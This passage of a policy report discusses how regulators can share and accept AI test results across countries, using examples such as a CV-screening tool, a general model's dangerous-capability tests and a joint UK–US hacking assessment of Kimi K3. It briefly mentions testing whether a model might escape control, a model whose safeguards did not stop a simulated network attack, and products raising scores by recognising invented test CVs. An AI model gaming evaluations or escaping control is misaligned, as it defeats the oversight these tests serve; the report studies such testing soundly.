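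The American agency reads English CVs, but its vacancies may require security clearances or unusual qualifications. White House rules also require it to test under realistic conditions. It can save money by reusing the Irish design, software and scoring rules. The expensive part of the retest is paying recruiters to label new CVs. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on each of 2,000 CVs, the labelling takes 200 hours of work.

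### Heron 4 in the EU, California and New York

The developer of Heron 4, the model behind ClaimGuide, can reuse much more. Suppose a public platform has tested Heron 4 for dangerous capabilities, with the model's safeguards reduced and with the level of effort the EU's code of practice calls for.

| What the evidence must show | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Heron could help a cyberattacker | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
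| How much it could help someone make a weapon capable of mass harm | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Whether it might escape control | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Whether it can manipulate people harmfully | Reuse | Reuse if the developer's framework covers this | Reuse if the developer's framework covers this |
| Whether its safeguards hold | Reuse if the filters are the same; otherwise retest | Reuse if the filters are the same; otherwise retest | Reuse if the filters are the same; otherwise retest |
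| What the retrained Heron 4.1 can do | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Whether thieves could steal its weights | Not testable on the model: security audit | Not testable on the model: security audit | Not testable on the model: security audit |
| Whether the developer kept its promises | Not testable: internal records | Not testable: internal records | Not testable: internal records |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Not testable: reasons in the report to the AI Office | Not testable: reasons in the published risk summary | Not testable: reasons in the published risk summary |

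Platforms that want to share results should start with tests of dangerous capabilities, even though sharing the questions is harder. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent in one country can do so in another, but judgments about whether an applicant is suitable may differ between countries.

The developer should run the most demanding version of the test first and write the shorter reports from its results. If it had started with a quick test for its California summary, with Heron's safeguards on, it would probably have had to repeat the work for the EU. Only the measurement can be reused, so the developer still has to send each authority the right documents.

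### Common tests with local thresholds

Authorities would probably agree on a single test much sooner than on a single pass mark, because the pass mark depends on the consequences of errors and on who catches them, and both vary from place to place.

Authorities should share the definition of what the test measures, the rules for writing questions, the software, the scoring and the record format. Each authority would supply its own language, laws, typical users and threshold, and would have to register the threshold before the test run.

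For this to work, the platform has to share more than a verdict. RoleSort gives every CV a score, so a single run shows what would happen at any cut-off:

| Cut-off | Suitable applicants shortlisted, of 400 | Unsuitable applicants shortlisted, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 376 (94%) | 480 (30%) |
| 70 | 356 (89%) | 288 (18%) |
| 80 | 308 (77%) | 112 (7%) |

Suppose that public employers in Ireland and Malta both receive English CVs like those in the test. The two countries can then apply different rules to the same results, without a second run. If Ireland requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 85%, it can use a cut-off of 70. If Malta requires at least 90%, it has to use a cut-off of 60, where the interval runs from about 91% to 96%, and its recruiters will read more unsuitable CVs as a result.

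Some test figures depend on the mix of applicants in the test and may not hold for an employer with a different mix. At a cut-off of 70, 55% of the people on RoleSort's shortlist are suitable, partly because one in five CVs in the test came from a suitable applicant. If only one in twenty applicants were suitable, the same error rates would produce a shortlist on which 21% are suitable. The platform should therefore report the two error rates separately and let each employer calculate what share of its own shortlist would be suitable.

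Small authorities may not have the staff to choose a threshold well. The platform could publish a default threshold, with the human baseline and the reasons for choosing it, and ask any authority that uses a different one to explain why.

### Three objections

Critics may worry that common tests will favour the lowest standard. The same worry already applies to sandboxes. The European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the possibility that providers will choose the less stringent ones. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on minimum elements for all kinds of sandboxes, but only in a recommendation, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

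Local thresholds remove part of the problem, since a lenient threshold in one country doesn't bind another. A vendor could still pass in the most lenient country and advertise the pass everywhere, so the report should print the score beside every registered threshold, including those the product missed. The test can also be too easy. If negotiators drop every question that one government dislikes, all the products may score 99%, and a strict authority won't be able to tell them apart. Any authority should be able to add harder questions at its own expense, and the others should be free to ignore the results.

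Training to the test is a stronger objection, because developers have more reason to cheat on a test that ten authorities use than on one used by a single authority, and one leak would damage all ten. The authorities can share the rules for writing questions while each keeps its own secret set. They would also give every product a small group of shared questions, perhaps a tenth of the total, to check that the sets are equally hard. If the sets were equally hard but RoleSort did much better on Ireland's than on Malta's, Ireland should suspect a leak.

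Vendors will also study the published rules, which is partly why they are published. If a vendor learns that hidden instructions count against it and blocks them, its product improves. But a score can also rise without the product getting better, as might happen if RoleSort learned to recognise the style of invented CVs. Comparing test results with a sample of real decisions would help to catch this.

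The last objection is that buyers will treat a test report as an approval. Some will, whatever the platform puts in the report, because busy purchasing managers prefer an approval to a list of duties. The platform can make this mistake less likely by listing the tested and untested duties on the first page, in the same size type, with the name of whoever is responsible for each decision. RoleSort's first page would list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as tested, and quality management, human oversight, data use and user information as untested.

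The participation agreement should also forbid the vendor from describing its product as "approved" or "AI Act compliant" on the basis of the report. Any advertisement that cites a score should give the version tested, the test date and a link to the report's first page. If RoleSort's provider advertises a score of 89% for a version the platform never tested, the platform should publish a correction and tell every authority that received the report.

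## Acceptance of results by other agencies and countries

Malta can apply its own threshold to Ireland's test of RoleSort only if it trusts the Irish laboratory. If Malta has to repeat the whole test, sharing the result saves no work. Other industries establish this trust through a chain of checks, but AI testing still lacks much of that chain.

### The chain of trust

Acceptance of a test result depends first on the laboratory that produced it. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to have competent staff, use validated methods, keep records that let someone repeat the work, and consider the uncertainty of each result. They must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

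An accreditation body then examines the laboratory and confirms that it is competent to run the tests listed in its "scope". Accreditation for testing smart locks, for example, does not cover testing chatbots. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their impartiality and the skill of their assessors.

Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. IAS, an accreditation body, says its membership of such an arrangement helps the laboratories it accredits get their reports accepted abroad (IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*). According to TRECCERT, a certification company, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over the two worldwide arrangements in January 2026.

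These agreements don't bind governments. A regulator has to accept a foreign report only if its own law or a treaty requires it, and such treaties cover one sector at a time. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998, but its section on inspections of medicine factories did not start working until 2017.

| Link | What exists for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competent laboratory | Skilled government institutes and private testers | Agreed test methods, and regular comparisons between laboratories |
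| Accreditation body | Accreditation in neighbouring fields | A common scope for testing models, and assessors who can judge it |
| Agreements between accreditation bodies | A worldwide arrangement that AI laboratories could join | Enough accredited AI laboratories to use it |
| Treaties between governments | Agreements on telecoms equipment, medicines and other products | An agreement that covers AI test results |

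Some recent accreditations have less to do with AI testing than they appear to. In Poland, NASK's "ICT/AI" testing facility gained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in June 2026, but for security tests of connected consumer devices (NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026)). BSI (2026) announced that three national bodies have accredited it to certify how organisations manage AI, which involves auditing their procedures, not their models. ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, accredited an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect the safety of robots and other physical AI. That laboratory serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own Halos system, so a foreign regulator might accept its competence but question its independence.

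Biometrics is a better precedent, because face recognition is also AI. A French accreditation lets CLR Labs' biometric assessments count across the EU, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, holds accreditation from NIST's programme (Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*). It tests to a published standard for detecting fakes, such as a mask held up to the camera. Nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for testing whether a chatbot explains benefit rules correctly.

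### How far laboratories differ

The best public evidence comes from the international network of government AI institutes, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises. All three were meant to improve methods rather than judge the models.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
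|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, and knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking tasks on Mistral Large only | Singapore (all languages), Japan and Australia (one each); Britain (hacking) |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Agent tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia (hacking) |

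The 2024 pilot is the most useful for judging acceptance, because three institutes ran the same benchmarks on the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, initially differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write before it had to stop. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%, while Britain's was 94.8%.

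On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the British institute scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean institute at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its prompts. None of the institutes had made a mistake, but they had measured slightly different things, and a reader who saw only "SQuAD 2.0" in a report would not know that.

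Laboratories in other fields check their agreement with a ratio:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are two laboratories' results and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% margins of error. If E is above 1, the laboratories look for a cause. The British and American margins on GSM8K, 0.6 and 0.5 points, match the standard errors expected from its 1,319 questions, so the 95% margins are about twice as large. E is then about 1.0 for the corrected GSM8K scores, which is borderline, and about 9 for SQuAD 2.0. The margins account for sampling error but not for a laboratory's choice of prompt.

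Even the smaller gap could change a decision. The lower end of ClaimGuide's interval was 86.5%, and the pass mark was 86%. If another laboratory's method gave scores 1.6 points lower, as Britain's did on GSM8K, the lower end would be 84.9% and ClaimGuide would fail. Two platforms should therefore test several of the same models and publish the differences in scores before accepting each other's reports. If a gap remains, they can add it to the margin of error or agree on one method.

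The second exercise showed how much human judgement varies. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language checked the automated marks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the automated grader disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Four Korean reviewers also sometimes differed significantly from one another, and one reviewer could change their mind on a second reading.

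Differences in national law also affected the tests. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, no longer worked because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. An answer that one country marks as harmful may be lawful in another, even if the laboratories in both are competent.

Japan and Australia reran the tests in one language each to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no figure for the effect. It reports that agreeing on prompts and software at the start sped up the review of the hacking tests, a clear improvement on the pilot.

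Agents were harder to test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, automated graders and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of fraud and data-leak tasks, depending on the grader and language. In one set of hacking tasks, log searches found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If three laboratories had used that task, their scores would have agreed closely but all been too low.

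The report's key findings also contradict its detailed analysis. In the analysis, Model E did worse as the temperature setting rose while Model F was hardly affected, but the key findings have the two models the other way around. An agency that accepted only the summary could have configured the wrong model, which is a good reason to send the data along with the conclusions.

A country can take part in such an exercise without being able to check the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded the role of every member and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada, a rich country, has no documented runs either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country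 chose its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. This would be fairer and would also help acceptance, because a country that has never run the test has little basis for deciding whether to trust someone else's run.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it. The network has since turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, announced the first best-practice document and plans for more on agents, but no agreement among members to accept one another's results.

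### Britain and the United States test Kimi K3

Two governments can publish a joint finding quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

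ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

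The institutes also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network without help.

The institutes disclosed limits to the comparison. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders.

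For a third country, the main weakness is that the institutes published one combined set of results. Two governments endorse the finding, but readers can't see whether two laboratories got the same answer. The first such collaboration, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, wasn't a full replication either, because the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). If each institute had attacked the simulated network separately and published its own score for Kimi K3, Canada or Japan would have had some measure of how closely the institutes' results agree.

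A government that adopted the July finding as its view of Moonshot's models would also have been out of date within about three months, because Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. In December, Britain's institute found that the new model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks (UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

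### Three older schemes

FedRAMP lets many US agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. Under a 2022 law, an agency must presume that the assessment is adequate, but still decides for itself whether to use the service. The Government Accountability Office counted 926 agency authorisations through the programme in July 2019, up from 390 two years earlier. Reuse was still not universal, as 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed also used cloud services outside the programme, and one used 90 of them.

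The same arrangement would suit AI that several agencies buy. Suppose a chatbot's core tests take ten working days and the tests against an agency's own rules take two. Ten agencies would need 120 working days in total if each ran every test, but only 30 if they shared the core results. FedRAMP's older route also required one agency to go first and sponsor the company, so each agency had a reason to wait for another. A public platform can remove that reason to wait by running the core tests itself.

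Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, with about 30 member countries. It has seven assurance levels, and a higher level means a deeper examination, not necessarily a safer product. Members used to recognise one another's certificates up to level 4. Since a 2014 revision, they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product follows a detailed specification the members wrote together. A smaller European group recognised some smart-card certificates up to the highest level.

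Deeper examinations depend more on the examiner's judgement, so countries accept them from fewer partners. The same will probably be true of AI testing. Many countries could accept the results of an automated accuracy test with fixed questions, but if experts spend a month trying to defeat a model's safeguards, only governments that know those experts may accept their findings. The 2014 revision also suggests that writing the specification for each type of product jointly, before anyone tests it, could widen acceptance.

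When laboratories test products faster than officials can review the results, certificates are delayed. This happened with cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, and then NIST and Canada's cybersecurity centre review each report before issuing a certificate. In 2023 and 2024, vendors were waiting more than a year. Because a certificate covers a specific version, a vendor that fixed a security flaw could be left without a valid certificate for the safer version. Accrediting more laboratories does not shorten the wait for government review and may lengthen it.

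A year's wait would be a bigger problem for AI models than for cloud services. A developer that replaced its models as quickly as Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 would release six more in that time. Cloud services also change often, but an assessor can usually see which security control a change affects. Retraining a model may improve it on one task and make it worse on another, with no visible sign of which tasks were affected.

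Authorities should approve the laboratory and its method in advance, instead of reviewing each report from scratch. Malta could automatically accept every RoleSort report from the Irish platform unless it objected within ten working days, and audit a few reports each year. Ireland would have to tell Malta the same day if it corrected or withdrew a result. An accepted report should also expire everywhere on the date it expires in Ireland, so that other countries don't keep relying on results Ireland no longer considers valid.

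### What a foreign platform needs in the EU

EU law accepts foreign test reports more readily than foreign certificates. Because RoleSort's provider assesses its own compliance, it can file a report from an American or Korean platform. A regulator may find the report unconvincing, but the AI Act does not exclude a report just because the laboratory is foreign.

Certificates have to come from a notified body, which normally must be a legal entity in an EU country, designated by an authority there. Article 39 of the AI Act lets bodies in other countries do this work if the EU has an agreement with their country and they either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements. The agreements the EU made before the Act, with the United States, Japan and others, list other kinds of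 product.

So a foreign public platform would need its government to negotiate an agreement that covers AI, and would then have to qualify. The Act bars notified bodies from designing, selling or using the systems they assess, and from consultancy that could compromise their independence. A platform that helps vendors repair their products would have to give up that work or move it elsewhere. It would also need enough in-house expertise to judge outside testers, strict confidentiality, and liability insurance unless the state takes on liability.

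Subcontracting would be quicker. A notified body in the EU may subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the same requirements as the notified body. For example, a Korean platform could test a biometric system on Korean faces, and the notified body would decide what the result meant for the certificate.

Notified bodies have no role in assessing general-purpose models as such. There a foreign tester needs the AI Office's confidence more than a treaty.

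### How much to accept

| Degree of acceptance | What one authority sends another | What the receiving authority still does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Test design, software and scoring rules | Runs the test |
| Shared raw evidence | Transcripts, settings and individual scores | Re-marks a sample and draws its own conclusion |
| Accepted test report | The result and its uncertainty | Applies its own threshold and decides |
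| Accepted certificate | A finding that the product meets the requirements | Monitors the product in use |

For low-risk systems, such as software that transcribes council meetings, agencies can accept test reports from other agencies and countries now. They don't need a treaty, because a buyer may rely on any evidence it finds convincing. The buyer should check that the report covers the version and language it will use, and rerun perhaps 100 of the test questions. That would catch a broken setting or the wrong product, but not a two-point difference in scores.

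For high-risk systems, platforms can realistically accept each other's reports if they have compared their results on the same models and can see each other's raw evidence. Ireland and Malta could start by accepting results on RoleSort's accuracy with English CVs and test its fairness locally. A notified body's certificate is already valid in every EU member country. Certificates from outside the EU will need an Article 39 agreement, and the slow progress of similar treaties suggests this will take years. Meanwhile, accreditation can begin with narrow tests that have clear right answers.

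Most countries can share methods for testing security-sensitive models, but only close allies are likely to share raw evidence, since the transcripts may contain working attacks. Joint tests such as the one on Kimi K3 are the most cooperation that seems realistic soon. Governments will want to make the final decision themselves, and some see the subject partly as a contest. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the American centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement. An ally without its own laboratory should ask to take part in the test, with staff who can run the model and read the logs, before it agrees to rely on the result.
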